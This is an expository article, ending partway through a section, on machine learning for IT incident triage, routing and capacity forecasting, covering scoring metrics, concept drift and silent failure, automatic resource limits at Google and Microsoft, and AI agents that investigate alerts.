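# Machine learning for IT incident triage and capacity forecasting: validation, silent failure and human oversight

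## What incident-triage and capacity models do and how they are scored

Companies that run large computer systems, such as cloud providers and banks, use machine learning for incident triage and capacity forecasting. An incident is an unplanned disruption or degradation of an IT service. Triage means deciding how serious an incident is, what kind it is and which team should handle it. Capacity forecasting means predicting how much processor time, memory, storage or network capacity a service will need. Engineers used to do both jobs by hand and still do much of the work that way. The field that tries to automate these jobs is called AIOps, short for artificial intelligence for IT operations.

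A triage model works within minutes, and many of its mistakes are noticed quickly because the wrong team passes the incident on. A capacity model forecasts days to a year ahead, and its mistakes show up later, as idle machines or an outage. How far a company can let either model act on its own depends on what the model decides and what its test score measures.

### From alert to closure

Most incident reports come from monitors, programs that check telemetry (the measurements, logs and traces that running systems emit). When a measurement looks abnormal, the monitor sends an automatic message called an alert, which may become an incident. In *An Empirical Investigation of Incident Triage for Online Service Systems*, Chen, He and colleagues examined 20 Microsoft services, including Office 365 and Skype, and found that monitors had written about 91% of the incident reports.

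*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one alert from Microsoft's cloud. The monitor behind it opens a high-severity incident when more than 4% of one service's calls to other services have failed over the past 60 minutes. The alert's title contains the name of the service and its region. It is followed by a link to a troubleshooting guide and a list of error counts, which includes 52 failed calls to a second service, 13 timeouts and a few smaller entries. The cause was an application's expired secret keys, which appear in one of the smaller entries as the reason for 6 failed logins.

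The incident then needs a severity. Microsoft grades incidents from 0 (worst) to 4 by their potential effect on users. In the example a fixed rule sets the grade, but a model can also predict it from the text of the report. *How Incidental are the Incidents*, an analysis of incidents from 18 online services, found that many of the incidents that pile up over a short period do not matter, so an accurate grade is useful. *Triage in Software Engineering* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviews 234 papers and describes models that merge duplicate reports, rate severity, classify the type of problem and choose who gets it. Merging duplicates helps because one fault can set off the monitors of every service that depends on the faulty part.

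The next step is to send the incident to a team, which is called routing. At Microsoft the incident-management system phones the on-call engineers, who usually cannot find the cause quickly and so send the report to the team they think most suitable. Sending an incident to a team that is not responsible for its cause is called misrouting. *Scouts* (Gao, Yaseen and colleagues, 2020) describes how misrouting happens. For example, when a customer cannot connect to a database, the database team gets the first call. That team finds its processors, disks and query times healthy and brings in other teams. In one real case, a customer could not mount a file share. Engineers ruled out storage, the network, the load balancer and the provider's firewalls before they discovered that the customer had misconfigured a firewall on its own premises.

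A routing model predicts which team is responsible for an incident, using the report's text, telemetry or both. This is a narrower task than root cause analysis, which looks for what caused the incident. Language models now do some of the routing in production. *Intelligent Triage* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that ran across several Azure services for more than six months, and reports accuracy 10 percentage points higher and a shorter time to mitigate. Time to mitigate is measured from an incident's start or detection until it stops affecting users.

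Engineers usually mitigate an incident before they repair its cause, for example by rebooting a database server or undoing the latest update. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the serious generative-AI incidents that Chen and colleagues classified, but engineers ended only 7.6% of those incidents by changing code. For the expired keys, issuing new ones would be enough to restore service. Once the service is back, the team investigates the root cause, fixes it, records what it learned and closes the report. The closed report then becomes training data for the next triage model, with the team that resolved the incident as the correct answer.

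Models can also help before and after an incident is routed. Chen, Kang and colleagues, in *AIOps Innovations of Incident Management for Cloud Services*, describe a Microsoft project with three models. One predicts outages from alerting signals, another links related incidents and a third summarises them for the engineer on call.

### From usage data to machines

*SRE Best Practices for Capacity Management* (Quesada Torres and Colish, 2020) distinguishes how Google's engineers keep a service running now from how they keep it running three months, six months or a year from now. To plan further ahead, they start from past demand, project its growth, and add expected demand that past data doesn't reflect, such as demand from a marketing campaign or a new feature.

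Suppose the forecast is a peak of 100 requests per second. The service needs headroom, which is capacity above expected demand as a margin of safety, and much of it is there to cover failures. In Quesada Torres and Colish's worked example, a service runs as five copies in different regions and must survive the loss of any two. The remaining three must carry the full load, so each copy needs capacity for 34 requests per second, and the company must buy 170 in total. With only three copies, one copy must be able to carry the full load alone, so the total rises to 300. Redundancy also multiplies forecast errors, so if the forecast is off by 10 requests per second, the purchase is off by about 17 with five copies and 30 with three.

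*Prepared for the Unknown* (Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues, 2025) describes a capacity-forecasting system that the Dutch bank ING uses. It is a proof of concept that tracks processor and memory use on eight machines, giving 16 time series. Each series has its own model, an ensemble of decision trees whose inputs are the calendar, past values, averages over recent windows, and estimates of trend and seasonality. Once a week, each model predicts the next two weeks. ING wants to extend the system to many more machines because its engineers cannot keep reading thousands of usage curves by eye.

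A person or a program then has to turn the forecast into a decision. *CLOUDADV* (2026) describes a system that recommends sizes for rented virtual machines. The system puts telemetry on a regular time grid, fills gaps by interpolation and produces a probabilistic forecast. It then uses the forecast and a summary of recent use to recommend a machine size. This last step does not follow a fixed formula, so a good forecast can still lead to a poor recommendation.

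The decisions also differ in how easily a company can reverse them. A company can easily reverse autoscaling, the automatic adding or removing of machines in response to measured or predicted load, but not a hardware purchase. At Microsoft, according to *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (2025), business groups request whole clusters (sets of servers installed together) in a demand plan covering roughly the next year, and professional planners oversee the plan and its fulfilment.

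Too much capacity wastes money, while too little causes problems that depend on which resource runs out. When processors run short, requests queue and time out, and in the worst case the service stops until traffic falls. When storage fills up, writes fail. When memory runs out, programs crash, which reduces capacity further.

### How often incidents reach the wrong team

Microsoft researchers published two studies of misrouted incidents in 2019. One of them, *Continuous Incident Triage for Large-Scale Online Service Systems* by Chen, He and colleagues, examined six months of resolved incidents from eight services. The share of incidents that needed at least two assignments ranged from 5.43% to 68.26% across services, with a mean of 27.30%. Experienced on-call engineers had made the first assignments, and the researchers attribute the errors mainly to the incident reports, which often contain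 very little information. A misrouted incident went through an average of 11.32 discussion items before it reached the right team. Discussion about triage took about 30% of the time to mitigate, but the researchers calculated this from timestamps, which do not show whether anyone was working on the incident throughout.

In the 20-service study by Chen and colleagues, the share of reports reassigned varied more widely, from 4.11% to 91.58% depending on the service. The median was about 10.5%, and five services exceeded 40%. Engineers reassigned 41.42% of reports at severity level 1 and 14.81% at the less severe level 4, but only 1.39% at level 0, the most severe.

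This study is also the source of the often-repeated figure that reassignment makes triage 10.16 times longer. The figure is an average over the 20 services, whose individual multiples run from 1.09 to 24.32, and it is doubtful because each multiple equals one divided by the service's reassignment rate, within rounding. For example, the service that reassigned 4.11% of its reports has a multiple of 24.32, and the one that reassigned 91.58% has a multiple of 1.09. Independent measurements of delay would not follow this pattern. It would arise if the average triage time of reassigned reports were divided by the average over all reports, with every correctly assigned report counted as taking zero time. Chen and colleagues do not explain their calculation, so this is an inference, but if it is right, the 10.16 figure depends only on the reassignment rates and does not measure how long misrouting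 takes.

Better evidence on delay comes from Gao and colleagues, who studied nine months of logs from the team that runs Azure's physical network. Rerouted incidents took on average ten times as long to resolve as those sent straight to the responsible team, and the worst case involved 11 teams. *DeepTriage* (Pham, Jain and colleagues, 2020) reports the same factor for time to mitigate. Some of the gap must come from the incidents themselves, since a puzzling fault is harder both to route and to fix, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge this about their sample. They also read 200 rerouted incidents and found that 122 had involved at least one team unnecessarily, so much of the rerouting was avoidable.

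The paper's most useful numbers for judging a routing model are its estimates of the gains from perfect routing. Time to mitigate would fall by 32% for low-severity incidents and by 47.4% for medium-severity ones. These reductions are large, but far from tenfold. For high-severity incidents, the time would fall by only 0.15%, because every team joins those from the start.

Results look more encouraging in the 2025 study of generative-AI services by Chen and colleagues. It covers hundreds of thousands of Microsoft incidents from June 2020 to February 2024, excluding those still open. Of the incidents that monitors detected, 90.7% reached the right team on the first attempt. Of those that people reported, 14.3% needed reassignment. People reported 38.3% of all incidents, so by these figures roughly 11% of the total were reassigned, close to the median in the older 20-service study.

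The 90.7% is mostly due to a template that puts the service's name in the title of a monitor's alert, so the router hardly needs to infer anything. An incident that reaches the right team may also need no action, since 11.0% of the monitor-detected incidents were false alarms, compared with 3.8% in Microsoft's other services. Monitor-written reports are not always easy to route, because monitors also wrote most of the reports in 2019, when some services reassigned more than half. A routing model can therefore help most when a customer describes a symptom, or when the monitor that raised the alert belongs to a service affected by a fault elsewhere.

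### Scoring a triage model

Take 1,000 incidents, of which 100 belong to the network team. A model names the network team 110 times and is right 88 times.

| | Belongs to the network team | Belongs to another team |
|---|---|---|
| Model names the network team | 88 | 22 |
| Model does not name it | 12 | 878 |

Precision is the share of the model's positive answers that are right: 88 out of 110, or 80%. Recall is the share of true cases that the model finds: 88 out of 100, or 88%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two,

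$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.80 \times 0.88}{0.80 + 0.88} \approx 0.84$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a model cannot have a high F1 if either is low.

Accuracy counts every correct answer, including the 878 incidents that the model correctly did not assign to the network team, so the model scores 966 out of 1,000, or 96.6%. But a model that never names the network team still scores 90%, with a recall of zero. The problem is worse for smaller teams. If a team owns one incident in a thousand, a model that never names it scores 99.9%. Real data have this imbalance, and Pham and colleagues list the highly uneven spread of incidents over a large number of teams as the first difficulty of automated triage.

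F1 also has a weakness, because it treats false positives and misses as equally bad. Here the 22 false positives interrupt network engineers who have nothing to fix, and the 12 misses leave real network faults with people who cannot fix them. Which does more harm depends on the team and the time of day, and quite different mixtures of the two can produce the same F1.

When a model chooses among hundreds of teams, researchers often report how frequently the right team is its top choice, or among its top three or five. Chen and colleagues adapted six older methods for assigning software bugs to developers and tried them on ten of the Microsoft services. They trained the methods on the first half of the period and tested them on the second. The best method, a neural network, put the right team first for 71% of reports on average and among its top five for 85%.

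The same method's first choice was right only 52% of the time on reports that engineers had misrouted, which are the reports where a model can help. The overall score also includes the majority that engineers already route correctly, where a model can only match them or do harm. Triage scores should therefore appear beside the engineers' own first-time accuracy. That accuracy averaged about 78% across all 20 services, higher than the neural network's 71%, although the two averages cover different sets of services.

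In the eight-service study's companion experiment, Chen and colleagues built a model that updates its answer as engineers discuss the incident, and tested it on 14 services. Its accuracy rose from 64.1% after one discussion item to 72.9% after five. The model's score therefore depends on when someone asks for its answer, and waiting for five discussion items uses up some of the time the model was supposed to save.

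Scores for other parts of the workflow measure different tasks. For instance, the outage model in the Microsoft project of Chen and colleagues reached an F1 of 0.89 at predicting which signals amount to an outage, but that score does not show how well a model can find the right team.

### Scoring a capacity forecast

A forecast is hardly ever exactly right, so its score measures the size of the error. Percentages look natural for this and work badly. When a machine is idle and its true load is zero, the percentage error is infinite. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE, to avoid the problem. It divides the forecast's average error by the average error of a naive forecast that simply repeats the last value:

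$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\left|Y_t - \hat{Y}_t\right|}{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}\left|Y_i - Y_{i-1}\right|}$$

In the numerator, $Y_t$ is the actual value and $\hat{Y}_t$ is the forecast, over the $m$ test periods. The denominator uses the $n$ past values the model was trained on.

Say a server's processor use over five past hours was 50, 54, 52, 58 and 56%. A naive forecast, which repeats the previous hour's value, would have been off by 4, 2, 6 and 2 points, or 3.5 on average. For the next four hours, the model predicts 58, 61, 60 and 60%, and the actual values are 60, 62, 57 and 61%. Its errors are 2, 1, 3 and 1 points, or 1.75 on average. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) is 1.75 / 3.5 = 0.5, so the model's average error was half that of the naive forecast over the earlier hours.

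It is tempting to read any MASE above 1 as worse than useless, and for long horizons that is a mistake. The naive forecast in the denominator looks only one step ahead. ING's researchers worked with hourly averages and predicted up to two weeks ahead, and predicting a load two weeks from now is a much harder job than predicting it an hour from now. (The formula that Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues print also takes both averages over the same series, where Hyndman and Koehler take the denominator from past data only, so MASE values from different papers may not be comparable.)

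MASE also doesn't distinguish between forecasts that are too high and forecasts that are too low. A forecast that is always 5 points too high has the same MASE as one that is always 5 points too low, but the first wastes some electricity and the second may lead to an outage. This is one reason some operators prefer quantile forecasts, which estimate the level that demand will stay below with a stated probability.

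### When a model gets worse

All these scores measure a model's performance on past data. Its accuracy can later fall because of concept drift, a change over time in the data or in what they mean. In triage, ordinary maintenance causes this drift. Gao and colleagues point out that engineers keep fixing the causes of old incidents while components keep changing, so both the incident reports and the correct answers to them shift, often before there are enough new examples to retrain the model.

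Capacity data from ING's machines drifted in different ways. When the researchers did not retrain the forecasting models, the error for one server's processor use jumped within the first test weeks because the load had changed abruptly, then fell when the load returned to its old pattern. The error for memory use rose gradually on five of the eight machines. Most of the other series stayed fairly steady, so the risk of drift varies a lot between machines, even within one bank.

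Drift does most harm when it leads to silent failure, in which a model's answers become wrong but still look normal, and no error or alarm appears. A wrong severity rating can be harder to notice than misrouting, since a team that wrongly receives an incident usually objects. Suppose a model learned that a certain error message is harmless, and an update then makes the same message a sign of lost customer data. The model goes on grading these incidents as minor, and minor incidents can wait a long time. In the generative-AI study, Chen and colleagues found that low-severity incidents took much longer to mitigate than the others because they often sat unresolved.

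Spare capacity can hide an error in a capacity forecast. In the earlier example, five copies of a service can together handle 170 requests per second. If the model predicts a peak of 100 but the true peak is 120, the service still runs normally with all five copies, and also with four, which can handle 136. If a second copy fails, capacity drops to 102 and the service goes down, although its owners believed it could survive two failures. Comparing the forecast with actual traffic would have revealed the error weeks earlier, but neither users nor a monitor that checks only for slow or failed requests would have noticed it.

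Practitioners disagree about how to use such models. Some want the model to act automatically, at least where it is accurate and its mistakes have minor consequences. Others want it to advise an engineer, who makes the decision. Still others think a score for the model alone is little help in deciding how to use it, and that companies should test the engineer and model together.

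## The case for acting on capacity forecasts automatically

Engineers who let forecasts set resources without human approval argue that a large company has too many services for people to review, and that people who set capacity by hand request far more than they need. Google's experience supports both points. Its engineers used to set limits by hand on how much processor time and memory each job (a running service or computation) could use. They set these limits high because a job that exceeds them may slow down or crash. Google charges teams for what they reserve, whether or not they use it, but this has had only a limited effect because a shortage hurts a team much more than a smaller reservation helps it.

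People also rarely update the limits. In *Autopilot*, Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues (2020) found only 334 changes in a month across 10,000 jobs with manual limits. They assume that each change takes half an hour, so these took about a person-month. They think popular services need a new limit every two to four weeks. If all 10,000 jobs needed one change in a month, that month's work would take 5,000 hours, or roughly 30 full-time engineers.

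### Microsoft's backup scheduler

*Seagull* (Poppe, Amuneke and colleagues, 2021) describes a Microsoft system that predicts the load on database servers a day ahead and schedules backups accordingly. A backup competes with customers' queries for processor time, so it should run when the server is quiet. Before Seagull, an automated workflow set backup times regardless of customers' activity. When this caused problems, an engineer plotted the database's load over a week and picked a better time by hand, which nobody could do for millions of customers.

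The pipeline works as follows:

1. Once a week in each region, a query extracts every server's average processor load for each five-minute interval.
2. The pipeline validates the data against a file of expected columns and value ranges. It derives this file from the data, and an expert checks it once.
3. It computes features, such as how long a server has existed and whether its load is steady or follows a daily or weekly pattern.
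4. It trains a model, if the chosen method needs training, and deploys it where other programs can query it. It also tracks versions, so that it can go back to an earlier model that worked.
5. The model predicts each server's load for the day of its backup.
6. The pipeline compares earlier predictions with the actual load.
7. Every day, a scheduler looks at the servers due for a backup the next day. If the predictions for a server were accurate for the last three weeks, the scheduler moves its backup to the quietest predicted window. Otherwise the backup stays at its default time.

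The three-week test in the last step replaces a human approver. It excludes many servers, since 42% of those in a large sample existed for three weeks or less.

Microsoft's engineers also defined accuracy themselves, because a standard score such as MASE does not measure whether the model found the right backup window. They count a prediction as accurate if at least 90% of its points are no more than 10% above or 5% below the actual load. The lower bound is tighter because underestimating the load can put a backup in a busy period, while overestimating it does little harm.

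The deployed model simply uses the previous day's load as its forecast. Poppe and colleagues compared it with three machine-learning tools on servers without a steady or repeating load, and none was much more accurate. One tool, Prophet, took up to 15 hours to produce predictions for 100 servers. Using the previous day's load picked a correct window 99% of the time and predicted the load in that window accurately 96% of the time. Under the three-week test, 75% of the longer-lived servers were predictable.

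Microsoft deployed Seagull to schedule backups for tens of thousands of PostgreSQL and MySQL servers. On busy servers, it moved 7.7% of backups away from peaks in customer activity, which Poppe and colleagues equate to several hundred hours of better service a month. For another 91.1%, the default time was already as good, and for the remaining 1.2%, the system chose a wrong window. Both the gain and the harm from a mistake are modest, and no engineer has to check each server.

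### Google's automatic limits

Autopilot makes riskier decisions, because a memory limit that is too low can crash a job. It sets processor and memory limits for individual tasks (the copies of a program that make up a job) and can change the number of tasks. When Rzadca and colleagues wrote, the jobs it controlled accounted for over 48% of the resources used across Google's machines.

Autopilot summarises each job's use in five-minute intervals and gives recent intervals more weight. For memory, the weight of a measurement halves every 48 hours. The simpler of its two methods then chooses a statistic based on how much a shortage would harm the job. It uses average processor use for batch jobs that can tolerate delays, the 90th or 95th percentile for services that answer users, and the recent peak for jobs that can hardly tolerate running out of memory. Autopilot adds a safety margin of 10–15%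 and uses the highest recommendation from the past hour.

The second method uses machine learning to choose the settings for each job. It runs many small models that differ in how fast they discount old data and how large a margin they add. Each model selects the limit with the lowest total penalty, which combines the measurements above the limit, the measurements below it and any change to the limit. Autopilot then uses the model whose limits would have had the lowest penalty in the job's recent past. Both methods assume that the near future will resemble the recent past, so neither predicts a new trend.

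Rzadca and colleagues compared 20,000 jobs, 5,000 in each of four groups. Under a hard limit, Google's system kills a task as soon as it exceeds its memory limit. Under a soft limit, the system kills a task that exceeds its limit only if the machine is running short of memory. The last column counts the days on which a job lost at least five tasks or a seventh of its tasks, whichever was more.

| How the limit was set | Unused share of the memory limit | Job-days without an out-of-memory failure | Job-days with serious failures |
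|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, hard limit | 60% | 98.7% | 807 |
| By hand, soft limit | 46% | 97.5% | 994 |
| Autopilot, simple method | 31% | over 99.5% | 131 |
| Autopilot, machine learning | 23% | over 99.5% | 98 |

Automatic limits reduced both waste and failures, though part of the difference may come from the choice of jobs, because engineers may have kept manual limits on the jobs that were hardest to predict. A before-and-after comparison of 500 jobs that switched to Autopilot in the same month partly avoids this problem. Their average unused share fell from 75% to 20%, and the memory they wasted fell from the equivalent of 1,870 machines to 162. Job-days with an out-of-memory failure fell from 348 to 48. However, nearly all of these jobs also went from hard to soft limits, which may explain some of the drop in failures, and the sample includes only successful switches. Google ran randomised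 tests only on small groups of jobs, because switching a large production job needed its owner's consent.

The machine-learning method also caused more individual failures than the simple one, 0.013 per task per day against 0.002. Rzadca and colleagues accept this because most Google services run many copies of a task and can lose one without users noticing. A company whose programs cannot survive the loss of a copy would have to set higher limits and save less.

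Speed is another advantage. In one case, a new software version leaked memory, and the job, which had manual limits, began to fail at about 17:30. The on-call engineer did not manage to raise the limit until 19:30. Autopilot was running on this job only in simulation. Rzadca and colleagues think it would probably have prevented the failures by raising the limit earlier, giving the engineers time to find the leak.

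### Predicting how much load a service can take

Past use doesn't show how a service will behave at a load it has never had. *"Capacity Prediction" instead of "Capacity Planning"* (Boone, 2018) describes how Uber addressed this with its existing forecasts of trips, riders and drivers. Boone's team fitted a straight line relating the relevant number to each service's processor use, placed so that 99% of observations should stay below it. An ordinary regression line was unsafe because it runs through the middle of the data, so actual use is often above it.

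Uber's *Using Machine Learning to Ensure the Capacity Safety of Individual Microservices* (2019) describes a later system that forecasts each service's requests, response time and processor use. It removes periods when one data centre took over another's traffic, since these would distort the forecast. It averages the forecasts of three statistical models and tests them on past data, with a target error of 10–15%. A load-testing tool then sends the service extra traffic until it reaches the forecast level. If the service fails the test, it may need more capacity. The testing software can use the forecast's past error to determine whether the forecast is accurate enough to use, but in 2019 Uber had not yet automated the whole process.

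LinkedIn's system directly estimates headroom, which *CapPredictor* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) defines as the percentage by which load could grow before the service breaks its response-time target. A database that handles 1,000 queries a second and would become too slow at 1,400 has 40% headroom. If several resources could run short, the scarcest one determines the headroom of the whole service. The system fits a smooth curve relating response time to load and extends it beyond the observed loads. It sets the maximum load at the point where the upper bound of the predicted response time, rather than the average, reaches the target.

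LinkedIn's system predicted the range of response times for one data store well when it extrapolated from disk writes, with precision and recall both at 0.92. When it extrapolated from the number of keys read, recall was 1.00 but precision was only 0.29, because the predicted range was so wide that it included almost any value. LinkedIn sends the results to reports and dashboards, so its system is better evidence for prediction than for automatic action.

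### Why the average is the wrong target

A company that provisions for average demand runs short half the time if demand is as likely to be above the average as below it. Even a high percentile can mislead if every period counts equally. Rzadca and colleagues give the example of a load of 1 unit for nine periods and 10 units for the tenth. The 90th percentile over time is 1 unit, but a limit of 1 would leave 9 of the 19 units of work above it. Autopilot therefore weights each measurement by its load, which makes the 90th percentile 10 units.

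The right percentile depends on what each kind of error costs. Suppose that a missing machine costs nine times as much as an idle one, and call the cost of an idle machine 1. Adding one more machine wastes 1 if demand turns out to be lower, and saves 9 if demand turns out to be higher. The company should keep adding machines until these balance. If $p$ is the probability that existing machines are enough, that happens when

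$$p \times 1 = (1-p) \times 9, \quad \text{so} \quad p = \frac{9}{9+1} = 0.9$$

The company should therefore provision for the 90th percentile. If demand follows a normal distribution with a mean of 1,000 machines and a standard deviation of 100, the 90th percentile is 1,000 + 1.28 × 100, or about 1,128 machines. The expected cost of errors is about 175, compared with 399 if the company buys 1,000 machines. If a missing machine cost 99 times as much as an idle one, the target would be the 99th percentile, or about 1,233 machines.

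A model can learn to predict such a percentile directly if its training penalises errors in the same proportion. The usual penalty is the pinball loss. For actual demand $y$, forecast $\hat{y}$ and quantile $q$, it is

$$L_q(y,\hat{y}) = \begin{cases} q\,(y-\hat{y}) & \text{if } y \ge \hat{y} \\ (1-q)\,(\hat{y}-y) & \text{if } y < \hat{y} \end{cases}$$

If a 90% forecast is 1,128 machines and demand is 1,200, the forecast was 72 too low and the loss is 0.9 × 72 = 64.8. If demand is 1,056, the forecast was 72 too high and the loss is 0.1 × 72 = 7.2. A model that minimises the average of this loss will forecast a level that demand stays below about 90% of the time.

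This calculation assumes that each missing machine does the same harm. In practice, the tenth may do much more harm than the first, because an overloaded service can stop altogether. A company that is worried about this should choose a higher percentile.

Adding up the percentiles of many services would also be a mistake. If 100 independent services each have the demand in the example, the sum of their 90th percentiles is about 112,800 machines, while the 90th percentile of their total demand is only about 101,300, because their peaks rarely coincide. In *Take it to the Limit*, Bashir, Deng and colleagues (2021) applied a related idea at Google by predicting the peak of each machine's total load and letting the machine accept more work than its tasks' separate reservations would allow. This raised usable processor capacity by 10–16%. The saving shrinks when services are busy during the same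 hours.

### Checking coverage

Anyone who uses quantile forecasts should later check their coverage, meaning how often demand stayed below the forecast. A 90% forecast should be high enough in about 450 of 500 hours. If the hours were independent, the count would usually fall between 437 and 463, so a count of 410 would mean the forecasts were too low. Real hours are not independent, because one unusual day can produce many misses in a row, so it is also worth checking whether the misses cluster, for example on Monday mornings. Recorded use can't exceed the available capacity, so a shortage can hide some of the demand.

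A model can achieve high coverage by always predicting far too much, so high coverage is not enough by itself. *CloudCons* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports both overly wide ranges and ranges that usually miss the actual load, in tests on data from Huawei's cloud. The ranges were supposed to contain the actual load 95% of the time. Chronos 2's ranges contained it 92.5% of the time. TOTO's contained it 98.6% of the time but were about four times as wide. FlowState's contained it only 15.9% of the time, although its average error, measured by MASE, was among the best in the comparison. An operator who looked only at average error would have had no warning that FlowState's ranges were unreliable.

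### Which forecasting methods work best

Three recent comparisons on real cloud data have produced conflicting results for foundation models, the newest forecasting methods. These models are trained once on many kinds of time series and then forecast new series without further training.

Diao, Horn and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Algorithms for Intelligent Resource Scaling*, tested forecasts on 400 customers' clusters on Redshift, Amazon's data-warehouse service. Their baseline repeated the load from the same hour a week earlier. In typical hours, it came within a factor of two of the actual load in 60–80% of tests. For the three busiest hours of the day, it did so in only 20–40% of tests on the serverless version of Redshift, where Amazon adjusts capacity automatically. No single model consistently beat the baseline, and an early version of Chronos, a foundation model, did worse.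 Combining the baseline with models based on decision trees cut the error by 38–77% on serverless clusters, but the better combination's forecast of peak memory in the busiest hours was still off by a factor of 3.5 in the median test.

*Performance of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models on Cloud Data* (2025) reports similar results on data from four Huawei data centres. A simple linear model and a forecast that repeated an earlier season both beat every foundation model tested, and the repeated-season forecast typically had half the error of Google's TimesFM.

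A year later, Zhang and colleagues compared 14 models on data from Huawei, Microsoft's Azure and two Google clusters, and newer foundation models did best. The table gives the lowest MASE in each class. Zhang and colleagues calculate MASE by dividing a model's error by the naive forecast's error over the same test period, so a value below 1 means the model beat the naive forecast.

| Data | Statistical | Deep learning, trained on this data | Foundation model |
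|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 0.987 | 0.847 | 0.752 |
| Azure | 0.918 | 0.726 | 0.690 |
| Google, noisy cluster | 0.896 | 0.731 | 0.702 |
| Google, regular cluster | 0.943 | 0.870 | 0.846 |

The improvement probably comes from better models and from training data that now includes cloud workloads. The foundation models in the 2025 study were not trained on any. Foundation models also need no retraining when a workload changes, which is why *CLOUDADV* uses Chronos 2. *CLOUDADV* takes the higher of the past and predicted 95th percentiles and adds headroom. In a simulation, this cut the cost of seven machines by 52.9%, but seven machines is a very small sample, and an engineer still makes the final decision.

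More accurate forecasts did not lead to better decisions in tests by Zhang and colleagues. They used each model's forecasts to pack virtual machines onto as few physical machines as possible, then measured how often the actual load exceeded capacity. On Google's regular cluster, the foundation model Moirai 2 had a lower forecast error (MASE 0.852) than AutoETS, an older statistical method (0.987). The physical machines were equally full with both, but load exceeded capacity 8.3% of the time with Moirai 2 and 3.8% with AutoETS. Moirai 2 was more accurate on average but underestimated the combined peaks.

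The choice of percentile made a large difference. In a separate test with one common packing method, no model kept shortages below 1% of the time unless the researchers planned for the 80th percentile or higher. These results are consistent with those at Microsoft and Google, where very simple forecasts were good enough once engineers had designed the system to account for the consequences of each error.

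### Whether reactive scaling is enough

The main objection is that a company may not need forecasts, because it can keep some headroom and add machines when load rises. Poppe and colleagues offer evidence for this from their Seagull project, which they began so they could scale millions of SQL databases ahead of demand. At the time, scaling was too slow to start only after load rose. While they were building Seagull, Microsoft made scaling faster, and reacting to load became good enough for many of the databases.

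Supporters of forecasting argue that new capacity takes time to arrive. Diao and colleagues point out that a short burst of queries can be mostly over before extra machines are ready. Zhang and colleagues add that a fixed threshold triggers action only after a problem has started, and that it can also cause virtual machines to be moved needlessly after a brief fluctuation.

The headroom a reactive system needs depends on the delay in adding capacity. Panwar (2026), in *Infinity Is Not a Strategy*, compares this headroom to the safety stock a shop keeps, which must grow with the delivery time and the variability of demand. Suppose demand changes at random from day to day with a standard deviation of 10 machines. To be 99% sure of having enough, a company that can get machines in one day needs about 23 spare. If delivery takes 100 days, it needs about 233, because the standard deviation of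 the total change in demand grows with the square root of the delay. A forecast reduces the number of spare machines needed to the extent that it can predict the changes.

Much of what Autopilot does is reactive. It adds tasks to a job immediately, but for about three-quarters of the jobs whose task counts it adjusts, it waits two or three days before removing any. Fast reaction with enough headroom may work as well as a forecast when decisions take effect within minutes, but hardware that takes months to arrive requires a forecast. The successes at Microsoft and Google, however, come from decisions that a program could correct within days, so they are weak evidence for making hard-to-reverse hardware purchases from a forecast without approval.

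## The case for letting AI agents handle alerts

Engineers have far less time to decide what to do about an alert than about a capacity forecast, and alerts can arrive at any hour. Companies that build AI agents argue that engineers can no longer keep up, so an agent should investigate each alert and close or forward it before any engineer looks at it. An agent is a language model that works in several steps and can use tools, for example to query telemetry or run commands on systems.

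AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, says telemetry and incident counts keep growing while operations staffing stays flat. AI-written code may be adding to the load. In a survey by the monitoring company New Relic, 94% of leaders rated AI-generated code as higher quality during review, but 78% reported more incidents after deployment (DQ Channels, *Agent-to-Agent integration between New Relic and AWS DevOps agent accelerates incident resolution*). The president of NeuBird, another vendor, recalls customers who received millions of alerts a day (Stevens, 2026, *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*).

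All three companies sell agents or tools for agents, but arithmetic supports their argument. Bharadwaj and Tu (2026) found in *Agentic Observability* that on-call engineers at Adobe took an average of 18.4 minutes to diagnose an alert. At that rate, one engineer can investigate about 26 alerts in an eight-hour shift, and a million alerts would take about 38,000 shifts. A company with that many alerts must merge, filter or ignore nearly all of them. The strongest case for agents therefore compares them with what many alerts get now, which is a hurried glance or no investigation.

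Much of the work is also repetitive. A two-person team at the company STCLab reported that every alert required the same checks of metrics, logs and traces, which took 15 to 20 minutes (CNCF, 2026). At Adobe, one kind of alert fired 72 times in twelve weeks, and engineers followed the same four steps each time.

A fixed script could handle some of this, but each of the 72 Adobe alerts could involve a different page fragment, language and formatting error. An agent can choose its next query based on what the last one returned, so nobody has to write a rule for every variation. The argument applies only where the right response is predictable, whether or not most alerts are false alarms.

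### The triage loop

Consider the Microsoft alert described earlier, whose largest error count was for failed calls to a second service, although the real cause was an application's expired keys. An agent might handle it as follows:

1. **Read the alert.** The agent extracts the service, region, time window and error counts, and opens the linked troubleshooting guide.
2. **Query telemetry.** It retrieves the logs behind each count and checks when the failures began and whether anyone had just released new code.
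3. **Retrieve similar past incidents.** It searches closed reports for similar wording, and notes which team resolved each incident and how.
4. **Form a hypothesis.** The largest count suggests that the second service is down.
5. **Test the hypothesis.** If the second service were down, its other callers would be failing too. The agent checks them, finds them healthy and drops the idea. It then considers the expired keys, and checks whether the failures began when the keys expired.
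6. **Decide or escalate.** The agent forwards the incident to the team that owns the application, or issues new keys if it has permission. It can close an alert that needs no action. If no hypothesis survives, it calls an engineer and hands over what it has found.

The agent repeats the middle steps until the evidence supports one explanation or it reaches a limit on time or attempts. The fifth step matters most because an agent that stopped after the fourth would name the wrong cause in an equally readable report.

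How well the loop works also depends on what the agent can look up. The STCLab team concluded that its runbooks, the written instructions for particular alerts, mattered more than the model.

### Deciding who owns an incident

*Triangle* (Yu, Fang et al., 2025) describes a Microsoft system that uses agents to route incidents. Each team has an agent that works from a document describing the team's responsibilities and can query the team's monitoring data. When those responsibilities change, engineers only need to update the document.

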